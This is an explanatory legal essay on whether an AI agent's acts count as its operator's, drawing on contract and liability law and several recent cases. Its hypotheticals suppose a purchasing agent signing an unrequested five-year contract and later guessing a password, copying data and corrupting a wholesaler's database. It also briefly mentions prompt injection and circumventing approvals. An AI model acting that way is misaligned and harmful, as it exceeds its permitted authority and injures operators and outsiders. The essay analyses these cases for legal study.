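# How much autonomy an AI agent must show before its actions stop counting as the operator's

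## What it means for an agent's action to count as the operator's

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out steps towards it using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a command line. Its operator is the person or organisation that puts it to work and sets its instructions and permissions. Usually, the agent does what the operator asked, and the act clearly counts as the operator's. When the agent does something the operator did not ask for, a judge, regulator, insurer or engineer must decide whether the act still counts as the operator's. Lawyers call this step attribution, which means treating an act as a particular person's before considering what follows from it.

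In a hypothetical case, a company with forty staff runs a purchasing agent. The office manager gives it a one-line instruction to keep the office stocked with paper, toner and coffee, and to keep costs down. The manager connects it to the stockroom inventory, the company's purchasing account and its electronic signature service. For two months the agent places small orders. In the third month it finds a supplier that offers a large discount for a five-year commitment, and it signs the contract. The manager learns of this from the first invoice. Nobody had given the agent any instructions about long contracts. Whose act was the signing?

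### From a goal to a signature

An agent is built around a model, a program that turns text into text. A model cannot open a file or send an order on its own, so a second program, the harness, passes it the goal, runs whatever tool its reply requests (a "tool call") and feeds back the result. This cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, the model determines what the agent tries, while the harness controls whether it happens. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds two more components, the tools and the environment, which consists of the product in which the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach.

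In the office case, the loop might have run as follows. The model plans to check the stock, compare prices and place an order. It calls the inventory tool, which shows two weeks of toner left. It then calls the browser, which returns prices from three suppliers, one of them with the five-year discount. In its next reply, the model treats the discount as the cheapest way to meet the goal and calls the signature service. The harness has no rule about contracts, so it runs the call.

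Several people made choices that led to the signature. The manager worded the goal and connected a signature service to an agent whose job was buying toner. Whoever built the harness left out a rule requiring human approval before a signature; Anthropic's example of such a rule is an instruction to flag any expense over $100. Whoever trained the model influenced how readily it stops to ask. Anthropic describes putting its model, Claude, in ambiguous situations during training and reinforcing pausing over assuming. Finally, the model acted on one of several possible readings of "keep costs down". Only that last choice was the agent's in any sense, and it led to a signature because people had given the agent a way to sign without approval.

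### Whose act it could be instead

The software company that sells the purchasing agent as a product is the provider, and the company that trained the model inside it is the developer. One firm can be both, as Anthropic is with its coding agent, Claude Code. A business that builds its own agent on another company's model is both operator and provider. Real supply chains include more parties. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises a statement of English law on AI harms that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal panel, published in July 2026. The statement lists as participants data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties.

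So a finding that the signing was not the operator's act leaves open whether it was the provider's, the developer's, the agent's own, or nobody's.

The provider is a natural candidate if, for example, it sold the agent as limited to one-off orders and then removed the limit in an update. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2025), recognises in the guide to its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* that businesses now make contracts through systems that other firms run, and that these businesses have limited control over how the systems work. The model law does not affect any claim that a business has against such a firm.

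Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes in its autonomous mode. According to Whittaker's summary, however, the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it. Both points concern harm, and the Taskforce left contract formation out of its statement, so they apply to the office case only by analogy.

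Calling an action "the agent's own act" currently has no legal effect, though it may be a fair description of what happened. UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". English law reaches a similar result. Vicarious liability can make an employer liable for an employee's wrong even when the employer is not at fault, but Whittaker explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. The toner supplier therefore cannot sue the agent, or hold anyone vicariously liable for it as an employer could be for a clerk.

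*Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing fault through AI systems, describes how nobody could end up responsible for an agent's action. The user, the deployer and the developer can each cite the system's autonomy as the reason they neither intended nor foresaw the act. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

All this assumes that no outsider interfered. If the supplier had hidden text on its web page to make visiting agents sign, an attack called prompt injection, the supplier would be the obvious one to hold responsible.

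### Attribution, liability and blame

People who resist calling the signing the company's act are often objecting to the company's liability, its legal duty to pay or to suffer punishment. UNCITRAL's guide separates liability from attribution, which means identifying the person "behind" an output. Attribution is ordinarily a preliminary step and does not settle liability, which other law decides. Moral blame is separate from both and depends on what people knew and how they behaved.

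Suppose the purchasing agent orders 500 chairs when the office needs five. The company had tested the agent carefully for months and had no warning of such an error. A sales clerk at the furniture firm sees at once that an office of forty people can't want 500 chairs, but says nothing and ships them. The order is the company's act, since the company used the agent to place its orders. But the company may owe nothing, because contract law has rules for setting aside a bargain made by mistake, and the clerk's knowledge of the error is the kind of fact that determines whether they apply. Most people would blame the clerk, who never touched the agent. The order can therefore be attributed to the company even if no one is liable for it and someone outside the company is to blame.

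Attribution also differs from tracing, the factual work of finding out which operator's agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that tracing is hard because different parties hold the evidence. A service that an agent has damaged can see the harmful actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, but none of these identifies the model's vendor or the account behind the agent. This problem doesn't arise in the office case, because the contract has the company's name on it. But even a perfect trace does not settle every question of attribution. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority under which it acted. They call this shortfall the "legal attribution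 gap".

### What "autonomous" can mean

Autonomy has at least three senses, and an agent can have a great deal of one and little of another. The claim that an act stops being the operator's once the agent is autonomous enough is therefore ambiguous.

An agent can be called autonomous because it chooses how to reach a goal the operator sets, or because it chooses the goal as well. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, built their experiments around this difference, using a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one version, a user asks for money and specifies the hacking. In the next, the user asks only for money, and the system chooses to hack. In the last, the system also arrives at the goal itself, having inferred that wealth would increase its influence.

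The third sense is acting without review. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. UNCITRAL similarly defines an automated system by whether it can act without a person's necessary review or intervention. A system can be autonomous in this sense while choosing almost nothing. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has only a calculator as a tool and runs in the background all day with nobody watching.

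The office agent chose its means and acted without review. It is less clear whether it also chose a goal. Signing a five-year contract could be a means to cheap toner, or it could reflect a new goal, locking in a supplier, that the manager never had. The line between a means and a goal depends on how one describes the act, and no description is obviously right.

Legal drafters have noticed the ambiguity and responded in opposite ways. UNCITRAL avoids the word "autonomous" so as not to imply that systems have an independent will. The UK Taskforce makes autonomy the key characteristic of AI. According to Whittaker, it uses the term to mean that the relation between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque and users have limited control over the output. This meaning is closer to unforeseeability than to any of the three senses above.

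The distinction between what an agent can do alone and what its operator lets it do alone matters more in practice than any of those above. An employee may be able to complete a purchase and still need a manager's approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for applying this distinction at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess an agent's capability, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. They then decide separately how much autonomy to allow beneath that ceiling, given the risk, how reversible the agent's actions are, and who will answer for them. The paper includes the example of a data engineering agent that scored high on capability but that the company deliberately held to a lower level of autonomy.

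Evidence of what an agent can do is easily confused with evidence of what its operator permitted. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These measure what an agent could have done unaided, not what a particular operator permitted. Usage data come closer to measuring permission, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much it varies for the same product. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but a setting lets users approve all actions automatically. Newer users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases,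 from which Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause.

Whether more autonomy weakens the link to the operator depends on whether the operator granted it or the agent took it. An operator who turned approvals off chose to give the agent that autonomy, and has little basis for objecting that nobody approved what it did. It is much better evidence that an action was not the operator's if the agent got around an approval step that was switched on.

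### Beyond autonomy

Autonomy is also only one of the properties that matter. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions and profiles several systems. Three of those profiles appear below: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, with tools attached; and Waymo's self-driving car.

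| Dimension | What it measures | AlphaGo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without outside direction or control | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy | Causal effect on the environment, and how consequential that environment is | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | How far the agent can break a goal into subgoals and balance them | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | The range of tasks and domains it can handle | 1 | 3 | 2 |

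AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo's moves change only the board, so no court will ever have to rule on whose acts they were. Attribution becomes worth arguing about when an agent has efficacy, the ability to change things in the world. Generality affects what an operator could expect, since an agent that can do many kinds of things can surprise its operator in many ways. Goal complexity matters because an agent that breaks "keep costs down" into subgoals may arrive at one that nobody stated, which is how an instruction about toner could lead to a contract. The top grade for goal complexity covers both generating one's own goals and interpreting underspecified objectives, which is a problem here because the whole dispute about the office agent may be over which of those it did.

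Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have a very different profile with new tools or in a new setting. When the manager connected the signature service, the agent's efficacy rose that afternoon, although the model had not changed. An investigator therefore needs the agent's profile with the tools and permissions it had when it acted.

### The three criteria and the order of judging

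Any one of three criteria might be used to decide that an agent's act is not the operator's. The first is absence of instruction, meaning that the operator neither told the agent to do it nor allowed it. The second is unforeseeability, meaning that a reasonable person in the operator's position would not have expected an act or harm of that kind. The third is goal-directedness, meaning that the agent's behaviour makes most sense as the pursuit of some goal other than the one the operator gave it.

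Before applying the three tests, whoever is judging has to decide why they are asking whose act it was. A supplier enforcing a contract, an injured stranger seeking compensation and a prosecutor may all ask this, and the same fact can matter more to one than to another. The tests may well disagree. In the office case, no one told the agent to sign, but a cautious manager might have expected it from an agent with a signature tool and an order to save money, and signing seems to have served the manager's own goal.

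The last step is to decide whether any of those results is enough to stop the act from counting as the operator's. This is a separate decision because an act can meet one of the criteria and still be the operator's. UNCITRAL's model law, for instance, does not allow anyone to deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. Under that rule, even if the office manager proved that the five-year contract was a complete surprise, that alone would not stop the signature from counting as the company's.

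## When the question is whether the operator is bound by a contract or a statement

A toner supplier that wants to enforce a five-year contract has seen an order with a valid signature, but not the office manager's instruction to the agent, the agent's permissions or its record of tool calls. Contract law generally protects people in that position, because trade would be slow and risky if every seller had to investigate what each buyer privately intended. So the agent's freedom inside the company matters little at first, but it can matter more when the company tries to get out of the contract.

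### How the UN model law finds the person behind an act

UNCITRAL adopted its model law in July 2024 as a text for national legislatures to copy. Its rules apply equally to deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, whose output varies within a range of probabilities. Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce an agent's contract solely because no human looked at it. Under article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party that breaks a legal rule.

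Article 7 sets out how to decide whose action it was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, for example in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its parameters, who benefited, the nature and purpose of the contract, and the customs of the trade and of the parties. The action can be attributed to the user even if they didn't know about each step the system took, and a court doesn't have to work out what they were thinking.

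The agent's degree of autonomy is not among these factors. The guide does distinguish AI systems, which work towards predefined objectives, from simpler systems, which perform predefined actions. But UNCITRAL kept the word "autonomous" out of the law and "decision" out of article 5, because both words might suggest a system with a will of its own. The factors compare people with one another, so they can never attribute an act to the agent itself. Even if an agent became far more independent, its acts would still be attributed to whoever used it, unless someone else had a stronger link to those acts.

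In the office case, the signature is attributed to the company. There was no agreed procedure, since the company had never dealt with this supplier. The company deployed the agent, set its goal, connected the signature service and stood to gain from the discount, while the software provider did none of these things. The company's best argument is that it did not use the agent "for that purpose", because it used it to restock the office and not to make long commitments. This argument is weak because, if "purpose" meant the exact transaction the user had in mind, every unwanted act would fall outside article 7, and the article's rule that surprise alone does not defeat attribution would be pointless.

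### When the other side should have known

The company may still escape the contract under article 8, if its country has chosen to include it. UNCITRAL printed the whole article in square brackets to mark it as optional, because some of those drafting the law thought existing rules on mistake were enough. The starting point is that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system does. Article 8 makes an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an action if two conditions are both met:

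- the user could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The first condition is objective. According to UNCITRAL's guide, it depends on factors such as the type of transaction, trade practice and what information the user had about the system. The guide also records a demanding description of "unexpected" from the drafting sessions: the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms if it had known of the action from the outset. The article covers systems that worked exactly as designed, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders.

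A court could decide either way on whether the office company should have expected the five-year contract. The agent had placed only small orders for two months, and five years is a long time for an office of forty people to commit to one brand of toner. But the manager told the agent to save money and gave it the means to sign, and suppliers often offer discounts for long commitments.

The company probably fails on the second condition anyway. The supplier advertised a discount for a five-year term and received an order for one, so nothing about the order suggested a mistake. The answer would be different if the company had told the supplier that it bought only month to month, or if the supplier had hidden text on its page to make agents sign.

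The furniture firm in the earlier example could not rely on the order for 500 chairs, because the company had no reason to expect that order and the sales clerk recognised the error. The toner contract is binding even if it costs the company more than the chairs would have, because article 8 protects an operator only from surprises that the other side could recognise.

### Terms that businesses can write for themselves

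The model law has no force in a country until that country's legislature enacts it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, expected this to take time, since legislators have more pressing business. The model terms are clauses that companies can put into their own contracts in the meantime. They come from a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for European law. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute's governing bodies have not approved.

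The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome" because the drafters found no common understanding of the term. The definitions give different answers when applied to the toner contract.

| Definition | What the agent's action is compared with | Was the five-year contract unexpected? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The limits and purposes written into the parties' own contract | Yes, if that contract allowed only one-off orders |
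| B | What the parties could reasonably expect, given the system and its permitted uses | Arguable either way |
| C | The parameters or objectives that the user set | Probably not, since the manager asked for low costs and set no limit on length |

These definitions roughly match the three criteria of permission, foreseeability and goal, so people writing contracts already face a practical choice between those criteria.

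The draft also has four options for what follows from an unexpected outcome. Under option A, the user does not bear its legal effects. Under option B, the user may object promptly, and the two sides then review the action and may agree to drop it. Under option C, a user who gives prompt notice is freed from the deal, but may keep it if it turns out to be a good one. Under option D, a user who gives prompt notice is also freed, but a user who stays silent is held to the deal.

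None of the four requires the other side to have known that anything was wrong, so an operator can negotiate for protection that article 8 would not give it. In return, each party promises under the draft that its system's settings match the limits in the contract. The main weakness of this approach is that it only works between businesses that already have an agreement or trade on the same platform. It would not have helped the office company with a supplier it had never dealt with.

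### The American rule on electronic agents

In 1999 the US National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for the states to adopt, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA). According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under section 14, two "electronic agents", programs that people use to transact without reviewing each step, can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The commissioners explain in their comment that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

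Section 9 attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent, "the tool", as the person's own. In one of the comment's examples, which is close to the office case, a company programs a computer to order goods when inventory data fall within particular parameters, and the computer issues a purchase order in the company's name.

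The office agent differs because nobody gave it parameters of that kind. The commissioners assumed that a tool has no volition and can do only what its preset programming allows. But they predicted in their comment that agents might appear during the life of the Act "with the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and added that courts may then construe the definition accordingly.

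It does not explain what "accordingly" means. A court could read the definition broadly, so that the Act still covers such agents and their contracts bind their users. Or it could decide that an agent that devises its own instructions is no longer a tool, which would remove the reason for binding the user. The broad reading fits better with the Act's purpose of removing barriers to electronic commerce, and with the definition, which depends on the absence of human review and does not mention preset programming.

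Congress passed a similar rule in 2000 in the E-SIGN Act (codified as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*). Under the Act, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads this condition as leaving courts room to decide, and suggests that they will look at the authority the company gave the agent or appeared to give it.

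An American operator can therefore argue that the agent's behaviour was so far from anything the operator set in motion that the law should not attribute it to the operator. Article 7 of the model law would largely rule out this argument. A California statute bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but it concerns claims for harm.

UETA gives the operator little help once a court has attributed the contract to it. Under section 10, a person who makes an error while ordering from someone else's machine can cancel if the machine gave no chance to correct it. The person must also give prompt notice, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The machine's owner has no matching right. If the machine makes the error, the commissioners leave the outcome to any error-checking procedure the parties had agreed on, and otherwise to the ordinary law of mistake. The result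 under that law usually depends on what each side knew when the contract was made, which is hard to establish if computers acted for both sides.

### A price 250 times too high

The leading case on that question is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update that program, which stopped placing orders. Over the next few days the exchange ran short of offers. Its software then wrongly calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether could not cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

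The best price available came from B2C2, another trading firm. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written its trading program to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether if the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price from. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake.

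Four of the five judges held that the contracts were binding. No human on either side knew that the trades were happening, but the parties had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken in assuming that the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the trades.

Even if that counted as a relevant mistake, Quoine would have had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known of it. Because a program has no knowledge, the majority looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew. The trial judge had considered what Boonen knew when writing the program. The majority extended the period up to the moment of contract, to catch someone who learns of a mistake later and leaves the program running to exploit it. The test was whether Boonen wrote the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only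 a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and intending to profit from that. The courts found that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so he lacked the necessary knowledge.

Jonathan Mance dissented. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not accept every result unconditionally. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of these trades. The answer was easy, because Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning with the words "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the majority judged the trades in advance, without regard to their circumstances. The majority replied that it was artificial to imagine a human meeting that the parties had chosen not to have, and that the email showed only what Boonen knew afterwards.

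### What is left of the rule for a learned system

The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, which do what their programmers wrote and cannot develop responses of their own. An agent built on a language model normally generates its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. Switching off the randomness would make the office agent more repeatable, but still nobody would have typed the five-year contract into it. The court could trace the trades back to Boonen, who had chosen the price and typed the number 10 into his program. The toner contract traces back to the manager, the builder of the harness and the company that trained the model, none of whom had considered this supplier's offer.

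Part of the decision should still apply. People can make contracts through systems without knowing about the individual deals, because they chose to use those systems. The majority qualified this by saying that the parties accepted what their programs did, at least within the programmed parameters. For a learned agent, the nearest equivalent to those parameters is probably the set of permissions in the harness, which people chose and an investigator can check. The signature service was within those permissions.

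The rule about later knowledge also works well for learned agents, because the majority applied it to anyone running the program as well as to its author. If the manager reads the agent's logs, notices that it keeps finding suppliers who have misplaced a decimal point, and leaves it running to collect the savings, that knowledge counts even though nobody programmed the agent to do this. Alerts, logs and earlier incidents will therefore often be better evidence of what a learned agent's operator knew than the design documents.

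The search for a programmer who foresaw the mistake does not carry over to a learned system. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test works equally well for a learned system, because it depends on how the transaction would look to a person who saw it rather than on what a programmer foresaw.

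Article 8 is closer to Mance's view than to the majority's, since it covers what the other side should have known. But when both sides use agents, it leaves open whether a party like B2C2 should be treated as a trader looking at a price 250 times too high or as a trader who was asleep while a computer worked. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

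### Statements to customers and the public

What an agent tells people can also bind its operator. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ruled that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot's words as for the rest of its website.

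This case directly tested the idea that a system's acts can be its own, and the idea failed. But it was a small-claims case about a chatbot that answered customers' questions, as the airline intended. It does not settle whether an operator would be bound by promises an agent made to strangers it had contacted on its own initiative.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear with its search results. Google had argued that users can check the summaries and know not to trust AI blindly. The court disagreed and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling may not be final, since Schneier writes of what will follow "if the German ruling holds". Google built the model, supplied the service and ran it, so the case doesn't show how to divide responsibility when three different companies do those things.

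The German court's answer on trust is also useful for contracts. Knowing that AI systems make errors, as everyone does, is different from knowing that a particular output is an error. If general awareness were enough under article 8, any business that sold to an AI agent would risk losing the sale whenever the purchase surprised the buyer.

Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents like human staff. A company that hired people to write summaries would be responsible for their mistakes, and excusing the company when it uses AI would reward it for replacing them. The comparison works well for statements that a company publishes under its own name, but less well for contracts, because an employee who signs without actual or apparent authority does not always bind the employer.

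## When the question is who answers for harm or a crime

Unlike a business that chooses to deal with someone else's agent, people harmed by an agent have usually had no choice about dealing with it. Suppose the office company's purchasing agent, still trying to keep costs down, finds the staff login page of a toner wholesaler that the company has never dealt with. It guesses a password, copies the wholesaler's trade price list and corrupts the order database in the process. Repairs cost $30,000. Nobody at the office company asked for the break-in or knew about it until the wholesaler's lawyer wrote to them.

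The wholesaler wants its money back, and a prosecutor may want to know whether anyone committed a crime. The wholesaler might win by showing only that the company was careless, without showing that the break-in was the company's act. The prosecutor usually has to find a person with a guilty state of mind.

### Three routes to compensation

Claims for harm ordinarily rest on negligence. According to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a legislative staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a claimant must show that the defendant had a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A defendant breaches the duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm.

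In a negligence claim, the operator answers for its own carelessness. The wholesaler would argue that people at the office company were careless because they gave the agent an unrestricted browser, required no approval before it logged in to a new site and never read its logs. The committee noted that plaintiffs in AI cases have made this kind of argument, for example that people carelessly let children use a harmful chatbot.

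An agent's autonomy can both weaken and strengthen a negligence claim. If the agent devises its own methods, its operator can more easily argue that nobody could have expected the one that caused the harm. But the operator also decided to let such an agent run without review, and that decision may be the carelessness that the claimant alleges.

Under vicarious liability, the wholesaler would not have to prove that the company was careless, but an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee was acting within the scope of the job. The committee wondered whether owners of "rogue AI" would similarly argue that the AI had acted outside its duties. English law does not extend vicarious liability to AI systems, so owners would not need that argument to avoid it.

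If the law extended vicarious liability to AI agents, more autonomy could make the operator more likely to be liable, since the case for extending it is strongest where an agent most resembles a member of staff. The existing rule already makes the company answer for its human staff, so the company is liable if the office manager set the agent up carelessly.

Product liability falls mainly on whoever made or sold a defective product, so the wholesaler would bring this claim against the provider or the developer. Liability is often strict, so the claimant need not prove carelessness. The committee treated it as an open question whether AI applications are products. If they are, an agent's readiness to guess passwords to get cheaper toner looks like a design defect, and the more the agent chose for itself, the less the complaint concerns how the office used it. But a company that built its own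 agent on a model bought from another company could be both maker and operator. Some product claims also carry joint and several liability, under which the wholesaler could collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties.

### The defence that California abolished

In California, a defendant facing any of these claims can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

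The section defines AI as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The same rule therefore covers a simple chatbot and a highly independent agent, and the defence is unavailable at every level of autonomy.

The final text still lets a defendant present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and other evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity. The April 2025 version had no such clause. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the trade group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read that version as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

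In the wholesaler's case, the office company cannot argue that it is not responsible because the agent broke in on its own initiative. It can argue that no reasonable operator would have expected a purchasing agent to guess passwords. It can also offer evidence that the database was already corrupt when the agent logged in, or that the provider had removed a safeguard in an update. It probably cannot ask the court to assign half the fault to the agent, since that would be a partial version of the barred defence.

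The Assembly committee quoted an earlier analysis predicting that AI's autonomy would prompt defendants to argue that it "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The enacted text still allows that contention if it concerns what people could foresee. The agent's independence therefore remains relevant to the risk, but it is no longer a reason to treat the agent as the culprit.

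The change may make little practical difference, because the Assembly committee found no sign that anyone had used the defence in California and doubted that it would succeed. TechNet feared that the bill would create strict liability. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability, and the final text supports this. The Senate committee likewise wrote that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims.

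The statute may cause trouble by listing evidence on causation and foreseeability under "affirmative defense". A defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defence, but the plaintiff normally has to prove causation. The Senate analysis suggests the Legislature did not mean to shift that burden, though the committee wrote the analysis before the clause existed.

AB 316 also does not guarantee that anyone will pay. If the office company, the provider and the developer each show that they took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the break-in, a negligence claim fails against all three. The wholesaler then bears the loss unless it can prove that a product was defective.

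### Amazon's case against a shopping assistant

AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the agent, but it does not settle which of the people behind the agent is responsible. The Ninth Circuit, the US appeals court for the western states, had to decide that in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. In this case, the user is the operator and Perplexity is the provider.

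Before Comet's release, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant an identifying "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a browser to websites, so Amazon could not use one to identify and block it. Other technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter also failed. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), it alleged that the agent logged in to customers' accounts, made requests that resembled ordinary browsing and sent private account information to Perplexity's servers.

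Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that she did so because Amazon had not authorised the access and the customers' permission did not make up for that. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its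 agents had obtained. The order was due to start on 17 March but never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

On 4 August a panel of three judges set the injunction aside. The opinion, by Judge Milan Smith, depends on how the Assistant works:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
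2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the page.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Only the browser communicates with Amazon. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision, to "access" a computer means to enter it. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, because its servers had no contact with them. The Assistant could not have accessed them either, because the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and federal law defines that word as covering individuals, companies and other associations. The court wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The person who accessed Amazon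 was the user, with the Assistant's help.

The definition of "whoever" excludes the agent but not Perplexity, which is a company. Perplexity prevailed because of the path the messages took. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers actively directed each step inside customers' accounts. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the panel did not choose between these descriptions and held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entry.

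Neither of the nearest precedents fit exactly. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held liable a company whose own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a court refused to apply the Act to a browser extension that passively collected data already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more than the extension, but in both cases the maker's servers had no direct contact with the website.

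The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, shoppers might have faced prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The panel's reading does not entirely remove that worry. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring the same claims against users, since they are the ones accessing the site. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

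The California claim also failed. The state's statute defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person accesses a computer or causes the access.

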